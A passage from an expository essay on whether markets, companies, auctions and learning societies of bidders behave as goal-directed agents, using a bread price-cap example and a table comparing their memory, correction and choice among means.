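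Another test is whether a system still pursues the same outcome after the people in it are replaced. If a town's new residents dislike bread, the queue for it disappears, and nothing pushes the price towards 4 coins any more. But a company that loses all its staff in a year may still have the same customers and debts, and its new staff will work to serve those customers and pay those debts.

These tests work only if we state the market's supposed goal beforehand. In the table, the cost to buyers returns to 4, but with a queue the bakers' income falls by half. If some people mind waiting less than others, the bread will also go to people with time to spare rather than to those who would have paid most for it. If we chose the goal afterwards, we could say the market was protecting whichever of these things survived the price cap, which would be no more informative than saying that Dennett's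 lectern wants to stay where it is.

### What a single auction lacks

A company, a learning society of bidders and a market all have a past that affects what they do next. A company has its records, contracts and debts, the society has its learned bids, and the traders in a market have stocks and expectations. The three systems differ more in who corrects failures and who chooses between ways of getting the same result.

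| | Memory | Correction | Choice among means |
|---|---|---|---|
| One VCG auction | only the bids it has received | none | none, since one formula picks the outcome |
| Committee with a fixed voting rule | none, unless earlier decisions bind it | none | none |
| Company | records, contracts, debts | directors and staff who notice a shortfall | directors, who can also change the rules |
| Society of bidders while it learns | learned bids | components that lose money bid less | different components can win the right to act |
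| Market under a price cap | stocks, contracts, expectations | only where some trader profits | each trader, for his or her own ends |

Memory alone does little to make a system an agent. An auction website could store every bid it had received and still give the licences to Sam and Tom tomorrow. A company's directors can read last year's accounts, see that the auctions lost money and decide to sell in some other way. People in a market also look back and change their plans, but each checks a different set of accounts.
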